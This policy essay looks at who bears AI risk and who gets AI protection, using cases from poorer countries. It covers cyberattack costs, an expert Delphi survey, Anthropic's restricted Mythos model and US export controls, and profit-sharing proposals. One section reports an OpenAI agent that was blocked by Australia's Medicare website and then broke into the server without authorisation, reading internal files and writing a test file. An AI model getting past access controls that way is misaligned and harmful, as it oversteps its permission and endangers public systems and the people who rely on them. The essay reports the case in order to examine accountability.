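In April 2022 a criminal gang broke into the computers of Costa Rica's finance ministry and demanded a ransom. Over nearly two months, the attacks crippled more than 20 government agencies, including the social security system, which runs the public hospitals. Customs staff and doctors went back to paper forms. Costa Rica became the first country to declare a national emergency over a cyberattack. *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets* (Vergara Cobos 2024), a World Bank book, puts the cost at an estimated 2.4 percent of a year's GDP, or about nine days of output. Some of the trade that stopped in May probably happened in July instead, so the lasting loss may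 have been smaller.

AI could make attacks like this much more common, since a model that is good at finding software flaws can do work that used to require a skilled gang. Poorer countries are poorly equipped to resist them. The governments of Canada and the United States each spend more than $30 per person a year on cybersecurity, while those of India and Mexico spend less than $1. Between 2014 and 2023, the number of incidents publicly disclosed each year doubled in countries that began with strong commitments to cybersecurity and more than tripled in countries that began with weak ones. Vergara Cobos also reports estimates that an average incident does more economic damage in a developing country than in a rich one.

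These comparisons depend on a database that World Bank researchers built using AI to search millions of news articles in 98 languages. It contains more than 30,000 incidents, but Vergara Cobos thinks over 40 percent of all incidents go unreported. Attacks on private firms in poor countries are probably the most likely to be missing, because few of those countries require firms to disclose them.

Less connected places have less to lose from cyberattacks. Rich countries are the most exposed, and only about 30 percent of disclosed incidents happened in developing countries, where most people live. If hackers shut down every bank in Malawi for a week, a farmer who sells maize for cash, draws water from a well and has no online account might not be directly affected.

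Vergara Cobos suggests that the relative risk may be highest in some middle-income countries, which depend on computers more than most countries and protect them less. Costa Rica fits that description, and Kenya, where millions of people keep their money on their phones, may too. A shopkeeper in Nairobi may have a stronger claim to protection from this kind of danger than the farmer or the accountant.

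A farmer in Malawi isn't completely insulated from a cyberattack, because the damage spreads well beyond the computers it hits. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. It cost consumers more than $7.3 billion, four times the initial fall in profits at the companies it hit directly. An attack that closed a port in Mozambique could delay Malawi's fertiliser until after the rains had started, and the farmer would lose part of the harvest.

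The most exposed computer users are in places with few security engineers. A company that decides whether to release a powerful model by considering whether American banks and hospitals could cope would overlook them. Some defences, such as software patches, cost almost nothing to copy, but someone at the hospital in San José or Lilongwe still has to install them.

### How likely experts think catastrophe is

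Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts from 37 countries in September, October and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times, and between rounds each member sees the others' anonymous answers and reasons and may revise their own. The survey covered 24 risks. For each risk on which they had relevant knowledge, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the following five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and again assuming that both make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

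| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |

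The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance if nothing changes, and every risk at least a 5 percent chance even with pragmatic efforts. The percentages cannot be added because one event could belong to several categories.

These estimates also cover more than mass death, since a loss of more than $100 billion counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies. An expert assessing cyberattacks may well have been thinking of financial losses. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced much lower figures, between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do, and that those who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues.

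The money threshold also undercounts catastrophes in poor countries. Costa Rica's GDP was about $69 billion in 2022, so an attack that wiped out a year of its output would not have qualified. Even the loss of several years of Malawi's entire output would fall short. Measuring losses as a share of national income would count more catastrophes in small, poor countries, and might also change how risks rank.

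The panel's vulnerability ratings are little help in comparing Malawi with Canada, because nobody asked the experts to compare countries, and 79 percent of them came from Europe or North America. They rated information, finance and national security the most vulnerable industries, and gave agriculture only 2 or 3 out of 5. This ranking reflects how Saeri and colleagues defined vulnerability, which depends partly on how much people deal with AI or rely on it. A farmer who has never used AI scores low on that part, but could be among the first to die in a pandemic.

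### The agent in the Medicare portal

An AI model has already sought data from public services used by people who are not customers of the company running it. In June 2026, OpenAI researchers asked an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on its own, to research public spending on medicine. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from Australia's national health statistics agency, then turned to a website where Services Australia, a government agency, publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

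The website repeatedly blocked the agent's requests. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, told reporters that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer" (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). The agent got the server to carry out its instructions without an account or password. It then read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. This happened on 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia.

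Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed, drawing on documents the government later gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. Four weeks later, on 10 September, OpenAI told Australia by emailing an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, and Albanese announced it on 24 September, more than three months after it happened.

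The direct harm seems to have been small. The site held statistics, not patients' records, and OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had seen personal information, deleted anything or kept a way back in. Albanese said there was no evidence that any individual had been affected, though investigators were still working. The case is useful because it shows how the danger reached people, and because an equally persistent agent might have encountered a more sensitive system.

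Medicare covers almost everyone who lives in Australia, including people who have never opened ChatGPT. They could not have avoided the risk by refusing to be customers, because the agent that breached the healthcare system was not a product. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards on its public products. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) admits that the company's models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation "during internal training and evaluation". Keeping a model off the market therefore does not make people safe from it, whether or not they use AI.

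Australia was at least able to respond. Albanese complained directly to Sam Altman that OpenAI had taken too long. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew in for a parliamentary inquiry in October and described new measures to prevent a repeat. In November the government announced an AI safety regulator. Under the planned rules, described in ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government* (2026), frontier AI companies would have to keep security controls in place both during a model's development and after its release, and quickly report incidents such as a model acting against its developer's intentions. Companies that broke the rules would face fines. It remains unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

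Australia has a cybersecurity centre that works around the clock, but it found out about the breach only because OpenAI wrote to it. If the same breach had happened in Malawi, the government would have been at least as dependent on the company's honesty, and its president might have had more trouble reaching Altman by phone. Australia's planned rules would apply to companies that want to operate there, and they would have force because the Australian market is valuable. Malawi could pass the same law, but a company that sells almost nothing there would lose little by ignoring it. Countries that receive few of the benefits of AI therefore also have less power to limit its dangers.

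### Adding the dangers together

The ratio of the farmer's total risk to the accountant's depends mostly on how likely extinction is. Suppose, for illustration, that AI brings a 5 percent chance of a pandemic as deadly as the one Murray and colleagues modelled. That alone would give an average person in a developing country a 0.055 percent chance of dying, and an average person in a rich country about 0.012 percent. The table adds different chances of extinction to those figures.

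| Chance of extinction | Farmer's chance of death | Accountant's chance of death | Farmer's risk divided by accountant's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.055% | 0.012% | 4.8 |
| 0.01% | 0.065% | 0.022% | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.155% | 0.112% | 1.4 |
| 1% | 1.055% | 1.012% | 1.04 |

If the chance of extinction is as high as 1 percent, the two are in almost equal danger, because extinction kills everybody while even a terrible pandemic spares most people. If the chance is very small, the farmer is in several times as much danger as the other person. Many people who disagree about whether poor countries have a special claim to protection may be disagreeing about how likely extinction is.

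The pandemic figures are the weakest part of the calculation. An engineered virus might kill 20 percent of the people in one country and 5 percent in another, or the same share everywhere, and past outbreaks can't show which. A cyberattack or a war might reverse which of the two people is hurt more. It's also unclear how an AI that escaped its makers' control without killing everyone would treat places with few computers. It might ignore them, or it might try to take their land and minerals.

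Even a company that thinks extinction is the main danger has a reason to care about the gap. Vaccines, hospital equipment and early warnings can save people only in a catastrophe that some could survive, and in a pandemic the farmer would probably need that help more than the accountant. The near-equality in the last row of the table is a reason to reduce extinction risk for everyone, but it is not a basis for deciding where to send vaccines.

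## Who was protected when Anthropic restricted its Mythos model

In April 2026 Anthropic had to decide who would get a head start on repairing their software. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find security flaws and work out how to exploit them better than all but the most skilled people. Within weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Criminals with such a model could attack hospitals, banks and power companies anywhere, and many of the victims would be people who had never used AI.

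Anthropic decided not to release Mythos to the public. Instead, on 7 April, it gave about 50 organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems, an arrangement it called Project Glasswing.

### The first fifty partners

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. All 11 have their headquarters in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

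Anthropic had a good practical reason to start with software makers. If a technician at a hospital in Lilongwe found a flaw in Windows, only Microsoft could repair it properly, and every hospital that uses Windows could then get the repair. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA are also investors in Anthropic. Any list of critical software and hardware companies would include them, so their selection doesn't show favouritism, though it does mean that Anthropic chose some of its first beneficiaries from among its owners.

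Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which anyone may use and modify for free. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value because they pay for its own product. Hermansson and Hansson ask whether the decision-maker gains from the danger to others. Anthropic does to some extent, since partners pay for the model once the credits run out.

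Anthropic also called the work a security priority for democratic states and argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. Protecting software that everyone uses is compatible with keeping that lead, but the two goals conflict when someone outside the alliance asks for access.

### Banks and regulators left outside

Being American did not guarantee access to Mythos. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) quotes a speech of 1 May by Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, who said that "banks of all sizes" had expressed concern about access. The Treasury secretary and the Fed's chairman had called in only the largest banks to discuss the model.

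At the end of May, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that British banks had still not worked out access to Mythos. He argued that no country could handle such a risk alone, because financial systems are "so heavily interconnected".

The US government intervened on national security grounds after European banks had spent weeks asking for the model, according to the trade news site Payment Expert (*Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out*). The site names no official, so it is hard to tell how much of the exclusion was Anthropic's own choice.

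European officials got information about Mythos more easily than access to it. Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, confirmed that Anthropic had briefed the European Commission on the model's abilities and risks, Banking Exchange reported. Anthropic then turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said the EU would ensure it got access, if needed, once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered European banks its GPT-5.5 model to test their defences. A rival company has more reason to make such an offer to large European banks than to a savings cooperative in Malawi.

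Anthropic also reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks and finance ministries that Bailey chairs. Its members include India but only one African country, South Africa. A briefing is also less useful than access to the model, because it warns regulators without showing any bank where its own systems are weak.

FinDev Gateway, a website for people who bring financial services to the poor, published its *FinDev Guide to Mythos* in April. The guide covers microfinance lenders, mobile-money operators and community banks, which are closer to the farmer's position. FinDev Gateway could not tell whether the protection that Glasswing partners were developing would reach these institutions. Many cannot afford to build equivalent defences, and the International Monetary Fund had found that rules on financial cybersecurity in poorer countries were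 often inadequate.

Small lenders were already vulnerable to cyberattacks. In July 2024 criminals attacked one technology company that served small banks across rural India, and customers of nearly 300 institutions could not make digital payments or withdraw cash. FinDev Gateway's guide is good evidence that people could foresee the problem in April. It asked readers whether they saw AI-enabled attacks as a growing threat but reported no answers, so it tells us little about what small lenders wanted done.

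### The figure of 100 million people

By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic said that a successful attack on any partner's software could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The figure described a typical partner and was not a strict threshold, and Anthropic gave no estimates for individual partners.

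The figure includes everyone an attack would affect, whether or not they are Anthropic's customers. A farmer in Malawi counts as much as an accountant in Toronto, which is close to what the danger view requires.

The 100 million figure also favours organisations with enormous reach. Only 16 countries have more than 100 million people. A power company serving all of Malawi, with about 22 million people, would fall far short, as would one serving all of Canada. Counting people also ignores how badly an attack would hurt each of them. Suppose one attack would stop 120 million people from using a payment app for a day, and another would disrupt the public hospitals of a country of five million for 60 days, roughly as long as the attacks on Costa Rica lasted. The first affects 24 times as many people, but the second causes two and a half times as many person-days of disruption, and losing access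 to a hospital for even a day can be fatal.

Anthropic did not present the programme as sufficient. It thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If so, its 200 or so partners were at most one in a thousand of those who needed them. It planned to expand to many more places, but it expected many other companies to have equally capable models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards. Those who were last to get access might therefore still be waiting when attackers obtained similar tools.

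### How a repair reaches people without access

Most organisations build their systems partly from the same software. Linux, a free operating system, runs most of the world's servers, so a mobile-money company in Malawi probably depends on it. When a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in Linux, it privately tells the people who maintain Linux. They write a fix, and the firms that distribute Linux send it out in an update. Someone at the mobile-money company then installs the update.

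The company in Malawi doesn't need a contract with Anthropic to get the repair, and its customers don't need to know about the flaw. The strongest argument for Glasswing is that repairs are so easy to copy that 200 organisations could protect billions of people.

Protection can fail at each step, however. Anthropic found that partners were discovering flaws faster than anyone could verify, report and repair them. A clinic with a pirated copy of Windows, or a trader whose phone maker has stopped sending updates, may never receive the repair. Its release can even put them in more danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the repair changed.

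Some software is not widely shared. If the Indian company that served small rural banks wrote its own programs, engineers at JPMorganChase would have no reason to look for flaws in them. One supplier like that company could protect hundreds of lenders, so Anthropic's decision in June to admit more suppliers, whose software many other organisations use, was probably better for excluded people than admitting another 150 large banks would have been.

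### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. The public could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against helping with attacks. A small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either version, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched both off for everyone because, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it could not check users' nationality in time.

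The law firm Mayer Brown attributes the order to reports that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the flaws found in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

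Mayer Brown thinks the fear of foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, but that nothing in the department's past practice supported a worldwide ban on that ground. The rule Lutnick relied on concerns particular countries, and the department had for years advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export. The order would have required the same kind of licence for a hospital technician in Malawi as for an intelligence officer in Beijing.

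| Date in 2026 | General public | Glasswing partners | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5, for a small number | An offer of access, not yet in effect |
| 12 June | Neither new version | The older Mythos Preview, for some | No access |
| 26 June | Neither new version | Mythos 5, for more than 100 American organisations | No access |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | Mythos 5, for approved American organisations | No access |
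| September | Fable 5 | Mythos 5, for approved partners | Mythos 5, but not the newer version 5.1 |

Some partners could keep using Mythos Preview during the ban, Techzine reported, citing Bloomberg. American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after losing it. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still working with the government on access for its other partners, including those abroad.

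ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited until September for access to Mythos 5. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's offer had not yet led to any access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The ban contributed to the delay, but the two sides also spent months arguing over terms, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

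Axios (2026), in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, reported that losing the models had set back the cyber capabilities of American allies. The harm is hard to measure because an attack that a better defence would have stopped looks like any other attack. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, wrote that the order confirmed some of Europe's worst fears and set off a rush to build AI under national control. Linklaters noted that on 7 July the European Central Bank told the largest euro-area banks to submit plans by the end of October for defending themselves against AI-enabled attacks. The farmer's government has no AI industry to build up and few banks that could afford such a plan.

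### Who heard about the broken codes

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords private. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had, while testing unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards meant to withstand quantum computers, and both companies urged everyone to switch to those standards.

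The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, "promptly" by their own account, and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They named no other government. They chose not to publish exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders cannot judge how prompt they were.

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that American agencies gave the first public warning on 2 December, without naming the companies or the algorithms. The next day Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that it already knew. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and that questions about who had made it were "for NSA", the US National Security Agency. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) does not say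 when Britain heard. Other close allies may have heard the same way, but governments outside that circle had to rely on the public warning.

There are good reasons to tell very few people about such a weakness. Each additional government could leak or exploit the details, and some would. Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published its model's attacks on two cryptographic methods in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Unlike the December findings, those attacks affected no system in use.

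The secrecy probably did the farmer little harm. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, and said that people with reputable services and automatic updates would get the stronger protection without doing anything. A foreign ministry in a poor country has more reason to worry. The NSA protects American networks but also spies on foreign ones, and Anthropic engineers reportedly help it use Mythos in operations against adversaries (Chatham House, 2026, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*). Telling the US government first therefore gave a possible eavesdropper advance notice. There is no public evidence that the NSA used the weaknesses to spy, but a diplomat in Lilongwe has no way to check.

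The companies could have reduced this worry without revealing the mathematics. The safer standards already existed, so advice to switch sooner would have been useful to any government, and the American agencies gave that advice to everybody on 2 December. Poorer countries lack the engineers to act on it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the safer standards in the first half of 2027. Britain is allowing until the end of 2030 for its highest-priority systems.

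### Judging the choices

Withholding Mythos Preview from the public is the easiest choice to defend because it kept the model away from criminals everywhere. It also delayed the model's benefits, which someone who holds the gains view could object to, but the delay was short because Anthropic released Fable 5 worldwide, with safeguards, nine weeks later.

The choice of partners is harder to assess because their work included searching both widely shared software and their own private systems. Searching Linux for flaws protects almost everyone, and the danger view supports giving that work to whoever can do it best. When JPMorganChase searches its own systems, the benefit goes mainly to its customers and shareholders. The bank's large number of customers is some reason to include it, but the danger view doesn't explain why they should come before the customers of a mobile-money company in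 Nairobi, who may have no other savings and no deposit insurance.

The people left out may also have a complaint about fairness that the danger view does not cover. The partners received a valuable service, much of it free, from a project that exists because Anthropic built a dangerous model. Small lenders faced the same danger and had to wait. People who hold the unfairness view can ask Anthropic to do something in addition to serving the partners, and the $4 million for open-source groups is a modest example. They need not argue that Anthropic should have served the lenders first, which might have left Linux unrepaired.

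Anthropic's best reply is that it did not create the flaws and that rivals would soon have found them anyway. Reporting by Kutler and Weldon partly supports this, since by July people were comparing a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, with Fable 5. If an equally capable model was coming regardless, a few months of repairs left most people safer. Steigleder's stricter test requires that each exposed person be better protected overall. Someone whose bank installs updates may well be, but the clinic with the pirated copy of Windows probably isn't, because its attackers are better equipped and its defences haven't changed.

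### When a government sets the limit

The June order showed that a government can stop a frontier AI model within hours, which many people had doubted. Barring foreigners might have kept the model from Russian intelligence, but it also took a defensive tool from allies and left American criminals legally free to use it. The ban applied to everyone only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality.

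Anthropic chose the partners in April, and the Commerce Department decided in June who could keep access. People in Malawi had no part in either decision. Ten days before the department's order, the president had set up a voluntary system for testing models before release. In a letter of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked the department who would decide whether access could return, and whether it had sent similar orders to other companies. Members of Congress had to ask for this information, so a Malawian regulator had little hope of getting it.

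Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants them to do so through a transparent process set out in law. Predictable rules benefit both the company and defenders abroad. A hospital supplier in Kenya would be unwise to build its security around a tool it could suddenly lose. Chatham House adds that controls applied just before release do not slow the development of more powerful models. They also would not have stopped OpenAI's internal agent from entering Australia's Medicare site.

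To settle the dispute, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models, technical staff to help test them, a large amount of computing power and rapid warning of serious failures in its safeguards. This gives American officials a much better chance of catching a dangerous model, which would also benefit people elsewhere. But the officials answer to American voters. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a December statement by Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, describing the safety, security and prosperity of the American people as the administration's "North Star". Clayton also told the companies to act in the interest of the world.

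Other governments can bargain for their own access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is helping the Commission build a secure platform for testing advanced models, due by the end of 2026. The EU has about 450 million consumers and a law that lets it fine AI companies, but ENISA waited three months for access to a model that American organisations had regained access to in two weeks.

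## How a company could honour the claim

Malawi has none of the EU's bargaining power, so for now the farmer depends on what AI companies choose to do and on promises they have already made. The companies could make their models less dangerous, help people abroad protect themselves, share their gains, pay for the harm they cause, or let the people at risk take part in decisions.

### A limit for people who gain nothing

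The formula for acceptable risk gives zero for anyone who gains nothing, and no company could meet that limit. Regulators of dangerous industries have had to choose limits that firms can meet, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive allows less risk for people who gain less. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) put the highest tolerable risk of death at about one in 1,000 a year for workers and one in 10,000 a year for members of the public who live with a danger for the sake of the wider society. Whoever creates the danger must also reduce it further unless the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the reduction in risk.

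Workers chose the job and earn a wage from it, so the tenfold difference may reflect consent as much as benefit. It also does not distinguish the farmer from the accountant, since both are members of the public. But a regulator has defended it to people who got nothing directly from the factory next door.

Hubinger estimates a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade, or about 1 percent a year. That is 100 times the British limit for the public, which is one in 10,000 a year, and ten times the limit for workers. If five companies were building such models, they would have to share the public limit, so each could impose a risk of at most one in 50,000 a year. There is a case for a stricter limit, because an extinction risk of one in 10,000 a year means 830,000 deaths a year on average, more than malaria causes.

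The risk is hard to measure. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail from long records of its pumps and valves, but nobody has such records for a machine more capable than people. A company can only turn the limit into rules that outsiders can check, such as a promise not to train a more capable model until its safeguards have passed particular tests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy works roughly this way, tying precautions to what the models can do. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company warned investors on 2 November that it might "imminently" meet the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI. Eight days later it said it had met the definition. The farmer cannot learn from such a policy whether the remaining risk is one in 10,000 or one in ten.

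Lowering the risk fully satisfies supporters of the danger view, because it protects the farmer and the accountant equally. It also reduces the unfairness, because there is less danger to compensate for. Supporters of the gains view would object only if the limit delayed AI that would have helped the farmer.

Competition is the main obstacle. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the document that Anthropic had to file before selling shares to the public. He concluded that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. He also noted that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. Such a company could still publish the limit it would accept if named rivals accepted it too, and the evidence it would want from them. It would give up nothing if they refused, and governments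 would have a starting point for a binding rule.

### Warning everyone who could be hurt

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public until monitors in Sweden detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, governments had agreed a convention requiring states to notify every state that may be physically affected by a nuclear accident. A country with no reactors has the same right to a warning as one with fifty, because the right depends on exposure, as it should on the danger view.

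An AI company could follow this rule without waiting for a treaty. It would need a tested contact in every country, a deadline of a few days at most, and someone on duty to make the call. Many countries have a national computer emergency team that could take that call. Ten people working in shifts would cost a few million dollars a year. Under this rule, OpenAI would have phoned Canberra about the Medicare breach in August instead of sending an email in September.

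The company could tell every government that something has happened and what to do about it, but give the technical details only to people who can repair the flaw, to avoid helping attackers.

### Defences that poor countries can use

Many governments could do little with a warning, so a company that wanted to protect their people would also have to pay for defences. It could fund a search for flaws in the software that Malawi's hospitals and small banks rely on, which Project Glasswing's partners may have no reason to examine. The grant would have to cover engineers as well as free use of a model, because if the model found 500 flaws in the records system of a hospital with one technician, most would go unfixed.

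Flu research provides a precedent for pandemic risks. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 virus, objecting that foreign companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Four years later the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed new rules. Companies that use the WHO's network of flu laboratories now pay the WHO $28 million a year between them, largely to help poorer countries prepare, and vaccine makers promise it part of what they produce in a pandemic. AI companies whose models could help someone design a virus could pay into a similar fund. But Indonesia got its way partly because it had samples to withhold, and the farmer has nothing that an AI company needs.

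Health spending also provides some of the return that supporters of the unfairness view demand. A clinic with a reliable oxygen supply saves newborns and pneumonia patients every year, whether or not a catastrophe happens. People who hold the gains view should welcome health spending for the same reason, though it would offer no protection against extinction.

### The Windfall Clause

The best-known proposal for sharing the gains is the Windfall Clause, a promise by an AI company to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could explain them. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suggest that the donations work like an income tax, with a rate that rises with the company's profits. They measure profits as a share of world output so that inflation and ordinary growth do not raise the rate.

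| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. The company keeps the first $268 billion, then donates 1 percent of the next $2.41 trillion ($24 billion) and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). Its donations that year total $488 billion.

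World output is roughly $120 trillion, so the first donation would be due at a profit of about $120 billion. Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. If it had signed the clause, it would owe nothing even if all of that were profit.

The threshold is deliberately high, so that a company loses nothing to its rivals by paying before it has become enormously rich. A high threshold also makes the promise easier to defend to shareholders, because American courts judge corporate gifts by how reasonable they seemed at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked like modest pay for the head of a company recently valued at $100 million and eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion. They estimate that a company with a 1 percent chance of the windfall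 would have taken on an expected cost of about $650 million by signing in 2019. Discounting at their rate of 10 percent a year gives a figure closer to $1 billion, which is still modest for a large company.

That argument weakens as the windfall becomes more likely. A company that now saw a 10 percent chance of earning such profits from 2040 onwards would give away about $130 billion in expectation by signing, and shareholders would have much better grounds to object. Companies can probably no longer sign at a low expected cost.

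No frontier AI company is known to have adopted the clause. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the nonprofit received a large block of shares instead.

The clause was mainly a response to unemployment and inequality. O'Keefe and colleagues mention the farmer's complaint only in their conclusion, where they object to a few firms collecting the windfall when humanity "will have borne the risk of innovations along the way". *Democratising AI* (2023), which treats profit-sharing as one meaning of making AI democratic, adds that AI companies owe something for the human labour and creativity in their training data. This reason fits the accountant, who has posted online for years, better than a farmer who has never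 written anything a model could learn from.

The money also comes too late for anyone who wants a return for bearing the risk, because it arrives only if the gamble succeeds. Supporters of the danger view get nothing, since signatories don't have to make any model safer.

### Sharing between countries

Other proposals rely on governments. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), O'Keefe suggested that the United States and its allies regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits with countries that join them, and stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons are similarly supposed to get help with nuclear power. Malawi could easily promise not to build dangerous models. But if a country declined to join, its people would lose their share of the benefits while facing the same danger as people in countries that joined.

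Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024) argue in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* that rich states have a duty to cooperate under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, so sharing is not a favour. They would judge any arrangement by who receives the benefits, who bears the costs, who has a say in setting technical standards, and whether poorer countries gain the capacity to build AI themselves. The question of who bears the costs is closest to the farmer's complaint. However, the covenant binds states rather than companies, and it does not bind the United States, which has the most power over the leading companies but never ratified the covenant after signing it in 1977.

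### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said its primary duty was to humanity and promised to use any influence over artificial general intelligence for the benefit of all. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has the same mission. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) describes it as the largest American charity by assets.

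The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, roughly one dollar for every $4,000 it held. The comparison is harsh because the foundation had received its shares only in October and cannot quickly sell stock in a private company. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million.

Where the money goes matters more to the farmer. The 163 nonprofits that share $50 million in OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) are all in the United States. They put on plays, report local news and help people find housing. At $20,000 each, the same sum would employ 2,500 engineers for a year, or 100 for each of the 25 low-income countries.

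Another programme could reach Malawi. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific data that researchers can widely use. One project will help predict how the body absorbs a drug, which matters because about 90 percent of drug candidates fail in trials. If the data led to a cheaper malaria treatment, the farmer's children might benefit, though for now this is a forecast.

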